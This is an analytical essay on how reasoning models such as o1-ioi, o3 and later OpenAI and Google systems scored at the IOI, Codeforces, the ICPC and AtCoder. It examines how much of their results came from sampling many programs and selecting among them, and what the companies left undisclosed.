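OpenAI also calculated what the system would have scored without the limit. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection strategy, the score was 362.14, just above the gold threshold of 359.71. A member of OpenAI's reasoning team, who posts on Codeforces as yummy, published the programs behind this score after checking them on a copy of the IOI's grading system:

| Problem | Points | Programs needed |
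|---|---|---|
| Nile | 100 | 1 |
| Message | 79.64 | 1 |
| Tree | 30 | 2 |
| Hieroglyphs | 44 | 2 |
| Mosaic | 37 | 2 |
| Sphinx | 71.5 | 2 |
| Total | 362.14 | 10 |

On Sphinx, one program earned half the points on every subtask, 50 in all. The other earned full marks on the first three subtasks, which are worth 43 points. Counting the better result on each subtask gives 43 plus half of the remaining 57, or 71.5. (For Mosaic, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* gives 42 points, the sum of 22 and 20 for its two programs. Both programs solve subtask 1, which counts only once, and the total of 362.14 requires 37.)

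Ten programs thus earned all 362.14 points, and no problem needed more than two. With perfect selection, o1-ioi could have reached the gold threshold using at most two of its 50 submissions per problem. It fell short under the 50-submission limit because it failed to select those programs from the thousands it had generated.

### What selection lost

o1-ioi scored 213 points at the olympiad, where a hand-built strategy picked 50 programs per problem to submit. The score rose to 362.14 when the official grader ran 10,000 programs per problem on the hidden tests and the best result on each subtask counted. OpenAI presents these programs as ones that o1-ioi wrote during the olympiad, so the higher score required no extra generation. The 149-point difference between the scores is what the system lost through imperfect selection.

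Later descriptions sometimes conflate o1-ioi's results with and without the submission limit. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, write that o1-ioi achieved gold by generating up to 10,000 solutions per problem and filtering them with clustering and heuristics. With that filtering, o1-ioi scored 213. It passed the gold threshold only when OpenAI dropped both the filtering and the submission limit, which contest rules require.

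The random baseline makes it possible to say how good the strategy was. Random selection scored 156 and perfect selection 362.14, so the share of the gap that the strategy recovered was

(213 − 156) / (362.14 − 156) = 57 / 206.14 ≈ 28%

Fifty random samples from a large pool score the same on average as 50 fresh ones, so 156 is the model's Score@50. If OpenAI drew 10,000 samples per problem, 362.14 is its Score@10,000. Drawing 200 times as many samples then raised the highest score the system could have reached by 206 points, but raised its actual contest score by 57.

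Many of the points came from rare programs, which 50 random submissions usually miss. A selection strategy has to make these programs more likely to be submitted, because random submissions already include the common ones.

The 28% figure is uncertain because the 213 points come from a single contest, while 156 is an average over random choices, and OpenAI did not report how much either could vary. A single program for Message earned 79.64 points, so luck could account for a good part of the 57-point gain. If OpenAI drew 10,000 samples per subtask rather than per problem, 10,000 submissions would cover only part of the pool. Perfect selection from the whole pool might then have scored more than 362.14, in which case the strategy would have recovered less than 28% of the gap.

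The score of 362.14 also comes from a single set of samples. It exceeds the gold threshold by 2.43 points, less than the five points for the first subtask of Mosaic, so another set from the same model could easily have fallen short. With 10,000 attempts, a wrong program might also pass the hidden tests by chance. A Codeforces user who read the program for Message suspected this had happened, but later concluded that its method was correct.

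An independent test casts some doubt on how much the elaborate strategy and the 10,000 samples achieved. For *Open R1* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, ran more than 40 models on the 2024 problems. It drew 50 samples per subtask and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, taking them from each subtask in turn, starting with the hardest, as OpenAI had. It preferred the longest samples instead of using clustering and a learned scoring function. The public version of o1 came very close to the bronze threshold, as o1-ioi had, with a 200th of the samples if OpenAI drew 10,000 per subtask. The comparison isn't controlled, because the public o1 may have been a better model than the one OpenAI started from in 2024, and the problems had been online for six months. But OpenAI published no IOI result for o1-ioi with fewer samples or a simpler strategy, so we can't tell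 from its figures how much either contributed.

### The same model on Codeforces

On Codeforces, OpenAI did test the parts of the strategy in stages. These are the ratings from *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, with ten submissions per problem:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi without selection | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, only programs that pass the example tests | 2,092 | 96th |
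| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2,214 | 98th |

The additional training raised the rating by 134 points, the filter by 285, and the rest of the selection strategy by 122. The filter, the simplest part of the selection, therefore accounted for 70% of the 407 points that selection added. All four ratings come from the same procedure, though OpenAI gave no margins of error.

Submitting a program that fails the examples wastes one of only ten submissions. Discarding such programs first makes each submission more likely to be correct, as it did for AlphaCode. This filter also helps on problems the model would have solved anyway, because Codeforces gives fewer points after failed attempts and the filter prevents some of them.

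The size of the gain is surprising because o1-ioi can run the example tests itself. If it had always tested and repaired its programs before finishing a sample, the filter would have had nothing to remove. Evidently many samples still ended in programs that failed the examples, either because the model did not run the tests or because it couldn't fix the program, so its own testing did not yet replace an external check.

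Once filtering is done, clustering and ranking have to distinguish between programs that all pass the examples. This is harder, since passing even many short tests is weak evidence that a program is correct. Hugging Face took DeepSeek-R1 programs for seven problems, all of which had passed every publicly visible test, and submitted them to Codeforces, which shows only short tests in full. All seven failed. The researchers did not say how they picked the seven, so the result doesn't show how often such programs fail, but it does show that a program can pass every visible test and still be wrong.

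There is no IOI score for o1-ioi with the filter alone, so it is unknown whether the filter would have brought most of the 57 points there too. It could be expected to help less at the IOI, because a Codeforces problem needs one accepted program, while an IOI problem may need different programs for different subtasks, and the examples do not show which subtasks a program can solve. A slow program that works on small inputs can pass all the examples and still earn only the points for the easiest subtasks. The subtasks also share the 50 submissions. On Mosaic, which has at least five subtasks, an even division leaves at most ten submissions for each, about as many as a whole problem gets in OpenAI's Codeforces test.

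The Codeforces and IOI problems also differ. Eight of the twelve Codeforces contests in OpenAI's test set begin with a problem rated 800 or 900, and on easy problems a fair share of the programs that pass the examples are probably correct. At the IOI, more than half of the points under perfect selection came from programs that 50 random submissions usually missed. Two of the six IOI problems, Message and Sphinx, are also interactive, meaning the program exchanges data with the grader while it runs. This makes it harder to write test inputs and compare outputs. OpenAI left one Codeforces contest out of its test set because grading an interactive problem was inconvenient.

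The 407 Codeforces rating points can't be compared directly with the 57 IOI points because the scales differ. A fair comparison would use the share of the possible gain from perfect selection that the strategy achieved in each contest. That share is unknown for Codeforces because OpenAI did not report what o1-ioi's rating would have been if it could have submitted every sample.

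## o3 on Codeforces and on the 2024 olympiad problems

In February 2025, OpenAI published results for o3, the successor to o1, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. An early checkpoint, a version saved during training, reached a Codeforces rating of 2,724 (99.8th percentile) on the 12 contests where o1-ioi had reached 2,214. With a limit of 50 submissions per problem, a later checkpoint scored 395.64 points on the six problems of the 2024 IOI, about 36 above the gold threshold. Under the same limit, o1-ioi had scored 213.

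OpenAI used these results to argue that reinforcement learning can replace procedures like the one its engineers had built for o1-ioi. For o3, they dropped the separate subtask prompts and the clustering, but they still drew more than 1,000 samples per problem and chose a few to submit. For the Codeforces test, the paper's Appendix B lists how many samples were correct on each problem, so we can calculate how much of the result came from the individual samples and how much from selection.

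### Checking a fast program against a slow one

o1 could already run a draft on the example tests. OpenAI reports that o3 goes further when it is hard to tell whether a program is right. It often writes a second program that simply tries every possibility. This brute-force program would be too slow for the hidden tests, but it is simple enough that it is probably correct. o3 then runs both programs on small inputs and looks for differences.

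The paper shows one such check, for a problem about strings. o3's code generates random strings of one to four letters and goes through the possible values of a second parameter. For each combination, it takes the first, middle and last entries in the brute-force program's list of answers and compares them with the fast program's output. The two programs agreed in all 30 comparisons.

A check like this can catch mistakes that the few example tests miss. But it can't show that the fast program will finish in time on a large input, and if o3 has misread the problem, both programs may be wrong in the same way.

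o1-ioi's selection procedure also compared outputs on generated inputs, but it did so after the model had finished writing, and it had no reference program to show which output was right. o3 makes the comparison within a sample, while it can still repair the program. This should raise the share of correct samples, and it adds to their length. OpenAI credits such behaviour with making the hand-built selection procedure unnecessary, but it published no score for o3 without code execution, so the number of points this behaviour contributed is unknown.

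### 1,162 samples and ten submissions

In the main text, OpenAI says that o3 does not depend on coding-specific strategies defined by humans. However, according to Appendix B, OpenAI drew 1,162 samples for each Codeforces problem rather than just one, ranked them with a learned scoring function and submitted up to ten. The total across the 102 problems was about 118,500 samples. OpenAI does not describe how it trained the scoring function or what information the function used.

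AlphaCode drew up to a million samples per problem, about 860 times as many as o3's 1,162. The difference in tokens was probably much smaller, but OpenAI did not publish the length of o3's samples. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a later OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, wrote an average of 23,819 tokens per problem. If o3's samples had the same average length, they would contain about 28 million tokens in total. A million AlphaCode samples could contain at most 768 million, about 28 times as many.

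### What the ranking added

For each problem, Appendix B gives the number of correct samples out of 1,162, and therefore pass@1. Adding these values over all problems gives the number that a single sample per problem would solve on average. The appendix also gives pass@10 for randomly chosen samples, and shows whether o3 solved the problem with its ten highest-ranked samples. These are the totals, split by the problems' Codeforces difficulty:

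| Problem difficulty | Problems | One sample | Ten random submissions | Ten ranked submissions | At least one correct sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 or less | 43 | 33.0 | 38.6 | 40 | 41 |
| 2,001 to 3,000 | 37 | 12.3 | 21.4 | 30 | 33 |
| Above 3,000 | 22 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3 | 5 |
| All | 102 | 45.6 | 61.8 | 73 | 79 |
| Rating that fits the total | | about 2,115 | about 2,525 | about 2,830 | about 3,000 |

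The last row converts the totals into ratings with the method that *LiveCodeBench Pro* uses, leaving out its adjustment for prior expectations. If problem i has difficulty d_i, the fitted rating r is the one for which

number of problems solved = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((d_i − r)/400))

These ratings are rough and mainly useful for comparing the columns. They ignore solving time and failed submissions, which OpenAI counts. This may be one reason the 2,830 for ranked submissions differs from OpenAI's 2,724.

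A single sample per problem would solve about 46 problems on average, and perfect selection would solve 79. Ten random submissions account for about 16 of the 33 additional problems, and ranking accounts for 11.2 of the remaining 17.2, or 65%. The system missed the other six even though it had written a correct program for each. o1-ioi's strategy recovered about 28% of the possible gain at the IOI, but that contest gives partial credit and allows 50 submissions, so these shares don't show that o3's ranking was better.

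Ranking also reduced the number of submissions o3 needed. It solved 62 problems on the first submission, about as many as it would solve on average with ten random submissions per problem. Codeforces deducts points for failed attempts, so having fewer failures raised o3's rating.

Most of the gain from ranking came from problems that o3 rarely solved. On 17 problems, at least one but under 5% of the 1,162 samples were correct. Ten random submissions would solve about two of these problems on average, while ranked submissions solved 11. On another 62 problems, more than 5% of the samples were correct. Ranked submissions solved all of them, but ten random submissions would have solved about 60.

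### Problem 1916 E and the limits of the ranking

Problem 1916 E, from a contest on 30 December 2023, has a difficulty of 2,300. Six of o3's 1,162 samples were correct, or about one in 194. The chance that ten random submissions would include at least one of the six is

1 − C(1,156, 10) / C(1,162, 10) ≈ 5%

The scoring function ranked one of the six first, and o3 solved the problem without a failed submission. With only ten samples, o3 would probably have failed. Drawing 1,162 made the pool likely to contain a correct program, but o3 also needed good selection to submit it.

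o3 did not always find the same problems hard as people do. The next problem in that contest, 1916 F, has a difficulty of 2,900, and 369 samples were correct. Two others rated 2,700 each had more than 1,000 correct samples. In a different contest, only one sample was correct on problem 1943 B, whose difficulty is 2,000, and o3 did not solve it.

The scoring function also made mistakes. On 2002 F2, seven samples were correct, one more than on 1916 E, but none was among the ten submissions. On 2002 F1, with 12 correct samples, o3 succeeded on its ninth submission. On 1984 E, the first submission failed even though 849 samples, or 73% of the total, were correct.

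In the table, ranking solved every problem with at least nine correct samples, but only two of the eight problems with one to seven correct samples. It usually missed the correct programs when they made up less than about one in 150 samples.

No selection method could have solved the remaining 23 problems, because none of o3's samples was correct. Eighteen of them are rated 3,000 or higher. OpenAI estimated that o3 would rank among the top 200 active participants on Codeforces, but noted that the very best human competitors solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered. o3 solved 72% of the 102 problems with ranking, and would have solved 77% with perfect selection.

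### The 50 longest samples at the IOI

For each 2024 IOI problem, OpenAI gave o3 the complete statement, drew 1,024 samples, and submitted the 50 that had used the most compute. These were probably the samples with the longest reasoning.

This rule needs no test inputs, program runs or trained scorer, so it adds almost no compute beyond the sampling itself. OpenAI does not explain why it chose the rule. A sample may be long because the model tested its program, found a mistake and corrected it. At the IOI, a sample may also be shorter when the model attempts only an easy subtask instead of the whole problem. But reasoning can also be long because the model is stuck, and without clustering, many of the 50 programs may fail in the same way.

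OpenAI didn't report what 50 random samples from o3 would have scored, or what all 1,024 would have scored together. So we can't tell from its figures whether choosing the longest samples helped. (Samadi and colleagues later tested the same rule on an open-weight model.)

The result is still good evidence that o3 wrote better programs. With 50 submissions per problem, o3 scored 33.5 points more than the 362.14 that o1-ioi reached with 10,000. Better selection from those 10,000 programs could not have closed this gap, so o3 must have solved subtasks, or earned partial credit, that o1-ioi had not. However, each score comes from a single set of samples, and a few subtasks account for the difference.

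### How far o3 and o1-ioi are comparable

OpenAI used a later checkpoint of o3 for the IOI than for Codeforces, with more recent training data. So we don't know what the checkpoint rated 2,724 on Codeforces would have scored at the IOI, or how much better the later one was. OpenAI says that the later checkpoint's training data ended before the olympiad and that a search found none of the olympiad problems in it, but outsiders cannot check this.

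o1-ioi also competed during the olympiad itself, so its developers had to settle on a strategy before they saw the problems. OpenAI tested o3 afterwards, when the problems and hidden tests were already available. This made it possible to try several selection rules and report the best one. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tried any others.

The number of samples fell from at least 10,000 per problem for o1-ioi to 1,024 for o3. OpenAI did not publish the length of the samples or the size of the models, so it is unclear which system used more compute.

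o3's Codeforces rating is based on the median scores of human solvers, not on its own solving times. OpenAI says that o3's actual thinking time, with enough hardware to run all samples in parallel, would have produced a higher rating. The rating of 2,724 thus describes a contestant that solves o3's problems at a typical human pace.

OpenAI also ran each submission on all the hidden tests right away. During a contest, people see results only for a smaller set called pretests, and may learn later that a program that passed the pretests has failed the full tests. Seeing the full results immediately could have helped o3 on at most 11 problems, the ones it solved after at least one failure.

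o3's rating is 510 points higher than o1-ioi's, and both systems used selection. OpenAI gives o1-ioi's rating without selection as 1,807 but gives no such figure for o3. On the scale in the table above, ranking added about 300 points over ten random submissions. Subtracting 300 from o3's rating of 2,724 leaves about 2,420, roughly 600 points more than o1-ioi without selection. This is only an approximation because the scales differ, but the gap is too large to result from ranking alone, so most of it must come from better samples, through a better model, longer reasoning or both.

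### Independent ratings with one attempt

*LiveCodeBench Pro*, published four months after OpenAI's paper, seems at first to contradict it. The research team, which included medalists from international programming contests, collected 584 problems while the contests they came from were still running, before solutions appeared online. They gave each model one attempt and did not let it run code. Their results do not include o3. The best model they tested was o4-mini-high (o4-mini with its reasoning effort set to high), which they rated at 2,116, whereas OpenAI had reported 2,719 for o4-mini.

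They divided problems at the difficulties of 2,000 and 3,000, as the table above does. The share of problems solved per attempt can therefore be set next to o3's:

| Model, one attempt | 2,000 or less | 2,001 to 3,000 | Above 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early checkpoint, with code execution | 77% | 33% | 1% |
| o4-mini-high | 83% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 25% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 17% | 0% |

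The problems differ, so small differences in these shares mean little. But a single o3 sample did about as well as the models that *LiveCodeBench Pro* rates at around 2,000. The fitted rating for one o3 sample is about 2,115, almost the same as o4-mini-high's. The match is a coincidence, but it shows that the same model can accurately be rated near 2,100 with one attempt and above 2,700 with ten ranked submissions.

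The 0% result on hard problems is also consistent with OpenAI's table. On problems rated above 3,000, a single o3 sample was correct about once in 80 attempts, so a test with one attempt at each of several dozen such problems could easily find no solutions. OpenAI's system solved three of the 22 problems in this range, and on each of those three, between 34 and 143 of the 1,162 samples were correct.

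A model's rating also depended on which contests the researchers used. o4-mini-high had a rating of 2,174 in Division 2 contests and 1,840 in combined Division 1 and 2 contests, the type that makes up two-thirds of OpenAI's test set. Its rating also fell over time, from a peak above 2,300 to around 1,900 on the most recent contests. The researchers suggest that problem setters may have started to choose problems that are difficult for language models, to discourage cheating, or that contest styles may have changed. All of OpenAI's test contests took place before September 2024, so o3 might have had a lower rating on newer ones.

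### Attempts, tools and the gap to OpenAI's figures

*LiveCodeBench Pro* tries to explain why OpenAI's rating for o4-mini was 603 points higher than its own. Allowing up to ten attempts per problem raised the rating of o4-mini at medium reasoning effort from 1,793 to 2,334. This 541-point increase is somewhat larger than the roughly 410 points that the o3 table implies for ten random submissions. Even with ten attempts, o4-mini solved none of the hard problems.

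More attempts helped particularly on problems involving game theory, greedy algorithms or many special cases. A contestant can often guess the right rule for these problems without proving it, so each new attempt is a chance to try a different guess.

Even with ten attempts, o4-mini was still almost 400 points below OpenAI's figure, and the researchers conjectured that tools accounted for most of the difference. A model with a terminal can compile its program and run the example tests. It can also compare the program with a brute-force version, as o3 does, or calculate the answers for many small cases and look for a pattern.

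Some of their other findings support this. Without tools, o4-mini-high wrote an unusual number of programs that did not compile, perhaps because it had learned during training to rely on a compiler. The researchers also compared 125 failed submissions by o3-mini with 125 by people with similar ratings. O3-mini's programs failed a test printed in the problem statement in 45 more cases than the human programs did. Running the programs once would have revealed these errors.

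But the researchers calculated the 400 points as the gap left after accounting for attempts, and they don't give a rating for the same model with tools. Reasoning effort may explain part of the gap. With one attempt, o4-mini was rated 323 points higher at high effort than at medium, but the high setting was so expensive that the researchers stopped at three attempts. If OpenAI's 2,719 refers to high effort, the comparison with 2,334 includes the difference in effort.

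Selection could also explain much of the gap if OpenAI ranked o4-mini's samples the way it ranked o3's. Every o3 sample in OpenAI's table had access to tools, and ranking still added about 300 points over ten random submissions. The *LiveCodeBench Pro* result shows that several attempts add hundreds of points, but it doesn't show how much tools contribute.

The researchers also warn that some developers calculate ratings as if models could type instantly, which they estimate adds 200 to 300 points. This does not apply to o3's rating of 2,724, because OpenAI used the median scores of human solvers.

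### How much a few more attempts help

Two other benchmarks tested smaller increases in the number of attempts. In *CodeElo*, Quan and colleagues submitted up to eight programs per problem to Codeforces. Wang, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AetherCode*, ran each model four times on 456 problems from national and international olympiads and university contests. Competitive programmers helped write the tests, which correctly separated right from wrong in a collection of more than 30,000 human solutions. These are the shares of problems for which at least one attempt was correct:

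| Model | Benchmark | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 4 attempts | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | *CodeElo* | 26.9% | 33.9% | 39.7% | 40.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | *CodeElo* | 18.6% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 32.9% |
| o4-mini-high | *AetherCode* | 35.5% | 43.0% | 46.6% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | *AetherCode* | 32.7% | 39.8% | 46.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3-32B | *AetherCode* | 16.3% | 20.4% | 23.9% | not tested |
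| GPT-4o | *AetherCode* | 4.4% | 5.6% | 7.0% | not tested |

o1-mini gained 13 percentage points when allowed four attempts instead of one, but almost nothing more with eight. Quan and colleagues say their limit of eight may make ratings slightly too low, since people can keep submitting, but expect the benefit of additional attempts to shrink quickly.

The o3 table partly supports them. With perfect selection, going from one sample to ten added 16 solved problems, and going from ten to 1,162 added 17. The second step is about two tenfold increases, so the gain per tenfold increase roughly halved. The smaller gain was still large enough to matter if the system could pick out the correct programs.

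Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from extra attempts, which is true in percentage points. With four attempts instead of one, o4-mini-high gained 11.1 points, Qwen3-32B gained 7.6 and GPT-4o gained 2.6. But the order reverses when the gains are measured relative to the number of problems each model solved with one attempt. o4-mini-high solved 31% more, Qwen3-32B 47% more and GPT-4o 59% more. A strong model already solves many problems on the first attempt, so extra attempts can only help on the rest.

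*AetherCode* also limited each answer to 32,768 tokens. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, o4-mini-high sometimes wrote up to 100,000 tokens, so the limit may have cut off some of its attempts at hard problems. With a higher limit, it might have solved more problems in four attempts.

GPT-4.1, the best model in *AetherCode* that answered without long reasoning, solved 15.3% of the problems even with four attempts. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller reasoning model, solved 16.3% with one attempt.

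But longer answers didn't always bring a large improvement. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 3,600 tokens per problem with reasoning off and 19,100 with it on, but its rating rose only from 804 to 992. DeepSeek V3 wrote about 1,000 tokens per problem and had a rating of 557, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, wrote about 16,700 and reached 1,442. The gain probably depended on how well a model's training had taught it to use the additional tokens.

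### Ratings in 2026

Newer models have far higher ratings. In February 2026, Google reported a Codeforces rating of 3,455 for *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. Under the rating formula, a contestant at that level would finish ahead of one rated 2,724 about 98.5% of the time, though Google and OpenAI may have measured the ratings differently. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think model evaluation* (2026) says the company left GPT-5.2 out of the Codeforces comparison because its connection to OpenAI's service kept timing out.

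The Codeforces user dhuamanilu (2026) pointed out that Google labels the 3,455 rating "No tools", meaning that the model could not run code. If so, a model can now pass o3's rating by a wide margin without testing its programs. The label doesn't specify how many samples the model generated or how submissions were selected, so we can't tell whether the rating is for a single attempt.

LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2,887 on the *LiveCodeBench Pro* scale, compared with 2,116 for the best model in June 2025. The site links to a different benchmark's paper, so the figure needs confirmation. If it is correct and the test still allows only one attempt, without tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro earns a higher rating with a single attempt than o3 did with code execution, 1,162 samples and ten ranked submissions.

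## OpenAI and Google in the contests of 2025 and 2026, with compute undisclosed

OpenAI tested o3 on the 2024 olympiad problems after the contest. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Google entered newer systems in contests while people were working on the same problems, so the developers could not choose a selection rule afterwards or train on the problems. OpenAI had listed how many of 1,162 samples from o3 were correct on each Codeforces problem, but neither company has published the number of samples, their length or the hardware for the live contests.

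### The IOI in 2025

OpenAI's system scored 533.29 of 600 points in the olympiad's online track for AI systems. That is about 95 points above the gold threshold of 438.30, whereas o3 had been 36 points above the 2024 threshold. Only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher. The system had the contestants' five hours per day and limit of 50 submissions per problem, and no internet access. Wizwand's *Competitive Programming on IOI 2025*, a web page that collects results, gives these scores, with the problems identified by their initials:

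| Problem | OpenAI | Human winner | Contestant in 29th place |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| T | 75.29 | 100 | 44.83 |
| W | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| M | 65 | 91.23 | 72.89 |
| O | 100 | 100 | 37 |
| Total | 533.29 | 591.23 | 436.72 |

OpenAI lost 35 points on problem M, 24.71 on T and 7 on W. The winner lost points only on M. Even so, the contestant in 29th place, who missed gold by less than two points, scored about eight points more on M than OpenAI.

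OpenAI used several general-purpose reasoning models and trained none of them specifically for the IOI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025). The strongest of them had already reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. Another model and a basic heuristic chose which programs to submit. In 2024, o1-ioi needed generated test inputs, clustering and a hand-tuned scoring formula for this step. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown suggested that within a year the model alone might do better than any procedure the team could build around it.

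Selection may have mattered as much in 2025 despite the simpler procedure. An estimate like the 28% for o1-ioi isn't possible for 2025 because OpenAI didn't publish scores for random submissions or perfect selection. The models may have written programs that the system did not submit but that would have earned some of the missing 66.71 points.

### OpenAI at the ICPC World Finals

A few weeks later, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems of the 2025 ICPC World Finals in Baku. St. Petersburg State University, the best human team, solved 11. OpenAI competed in an onsite AI track under the same five-hour limit as the teams, according to its statement in VentureBeat's *Google and OpenAI's coding wins at university competition show enterprise AI* (2025). Its system received the same problem PDFs as the teams and submitted its programs to the contest's official judge.

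GPT-5, which OpenAI had already released, and an unreleased experimental model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which to submit. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad as saying that the first submission was correct on 11 problems. GPT-5 solved those 11, and the experimental model solved the hardest problem on the system's ninth submission.

OpenAI said the system had "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", meaning that its engineers built no special procedure for the contest. The system still generated several programs per problem and chose among them. Ahmed El-Kishky, who led the research, said in an interview that both models attempted the problems multiple times, but he did not say how many (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders*).

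Crouse also writes that the experimental model solved the last problem on its second attempt, which seems to contradict the count of nine submissions. Both figures could be right if GPT-5 wrote the first seven submissions and the experimental model wrote the last two. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had struggled with this problem, which fits that explanation, but OpenAI has not published which model wrote each rejected program.

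### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think at the ICPC

Google entered an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning model that explores several lines of thought in parallel. It competed remotely under the organizers' guidance, starting ten minutes after the human teams. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) reports that the model solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, for a total time of 677 minutes. It would have placed second among the university teams, ahead of the University of Tokyo, which also solved ten problems but had a total time of 1,116 minutes.

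Several Gemini agents each proposed a solution to a problem, ran code and tests in terminals, then improved their programs using the results of all attempts. AlphaCode generated its samples independently, so it could not use the mistakes in one to improve another. Lin and Cheng do not say how many agents Google used, how many rounds they ran or how the system decided when to submit.

Gemini also solved Problem C, which no university team solved. The problem describes liquid flowing through ducts into several reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and the task is to fill all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. The slowest reservoir determines the total time, so the program has to make the lowest fill rate as high as possible.

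Gemini gave each reservoir a priority, which we can write as w_i, with the priorities adding up to 1. By the minimax theorem,

max over duct settings of (smallest f_i) = min over priorities of (max over duct settings of Σ w_i f_i)

The right-hand side is easier to compute. For any fixed priorities, dynamic programming finds the best duct settings by combining the solutions of smaller subproblems. The resulting value is a bowl-shaped function of the priorities. Gemini's program found its minimum with nested ternary searches. Each search compares two points within a range and discards the third of the range that cannot contain the minimum.

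Another reason why no team solved Problem C may be that few tried it. The final scoreboard of ICPC (2025) shows that only four of the 139 teams submitted a program for it, once each. A team of three people with one computer has to decide which problems to attempt, and most teams may have left C for later or skipped it. A system that works on all 12 problems at once doesn't have to choose.

Lin and Cheng also report that a similar version of Gemini reached gold-medal level in internal tests on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals. Those problems were already public, so the live result is stronger evidence.

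### AtCoder's heuristic and algorithm finals

AtCoder, a Japanese contest website, invites the world's best competitors to its yearly World Tour Finals, which have two divisions. In the algorithm division, as at the ICPC, programs must give exact answers. The heuristic division has a single optimization problem with no known perfect solution, and better results earn more points. Pass@k does not apply there because there is no correct program. Contestants can keep improving their programs until time runs out.

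In 2025, an OpenAI model came second in the AtCoder heuristic final after running for ten hours without human help. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho, beat it by about 9.5%, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions* (2025). The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that the lead changed several times. OpenAI, which sponsored the event, did not name the model and did not compete in the algorithm division that year.

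In July 2026, OpenAI's system won both divisions, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). The heuristic final took two days. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) required contestants to wait five minutes between submissions, so a system could not use the official grader to test thousands of programs. It also barred submissions between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. The contest page doesn't specify whether a system could keep computing during those ten hours while the human contestants slept.

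The algorithm final lasted seven hours and had five problems, A to E. OpenAI's system solved all five and scored 8,300 points, compared with 4,300 for the best human. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved A, B and C quickly. After two hours and several attempts, it still had not solved D or E, but it solved D after about three hours and E later. None of the 12 human finalists solved C or E.

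Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the livestream that the system consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small harness to scale compute at test time. It had no internet access. OpenAI was still using a procedure around the model, though apparently a simple one, a year after Brown's remark about the model outperforming any such procedure. Minaiev added that OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier. This suggests that the model improved a great deal, but he gave no result for an older model with the same harness and compute.

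### What the companies disclosed

The table covers the five entries, all of them OpenAI's except for Google's at the ICPC.

| | OpenAI, IOI 2025 | OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | Google, ICPC 2025 | OpenAI, AtCoder 2025 | OpenAI, AtCoder 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | several general models, including the IMO model | GPT-5 and an unreleased model | advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | unnamed | comparable to GPT-5.6 |
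| Samples | number undisclosed | several per problem, number undisclosed | several agents, number undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Tokens | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Hardware | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Selection | another model and a basic heuristic | the unreleased model | agents tested and revised programs; final choice undisclosed | undisclosed | "small harness", details undisclosed |
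| Organizers' role | online AI track | onsite AI track, official judge | remote entry under their guidance | entry in the final | official exhibition match |

The organizers' involvement makes the scores credible, but it does not establish how the systems achieved them. Lin and Cheng note that the ICPC confirmed that Gemini's solutions were complete and accepted, but did not validate the system, the process or the underlying model.

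When OpenAI announced its IMO result, before the IOI and the ICPC finals, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, asked what the system had cost per problem and how the model differed from earlier ones. OpenAI had not answered when The Decoder published *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. His questions also matter for the programming contests, because OpenAI used the IMO model at the IOI. According to OpenAI's Jerry Tworek, the same reinforcement learning system had also helped train the model that came second at AtCoder.

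Competitive programmers raised similar questions about the ICPC. In a Codeforces discussion started by jonathanirvings, users asked how many programs the systems had generated, what this had cost and whether the models had tested their programs. One user objected that OpenAI had used a special test environment with fewer restrictions than the teams had, while Google had competed in something closer to a copy of the contest. OpenAI said that the judge graded its submissions in the same way as the teams' and at the same time, but this doesn't address how much hardware OpenAI could use.

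Willison reports that OpenAI's El-Kishky confirmed the models could compile and run programs in an isolated environment without internet access. OpenAI and Google both published the programs they submitted. Outsiders can check these solutions but can't see how many other programs the systems generated and discarded.

### What a correct first submission shows

At the ICPC, 11 of OpenAI's first submissions were correct. Its models may have written correct programs nearly every time, or the experimental model may have been good at picking out the correct ones from many.

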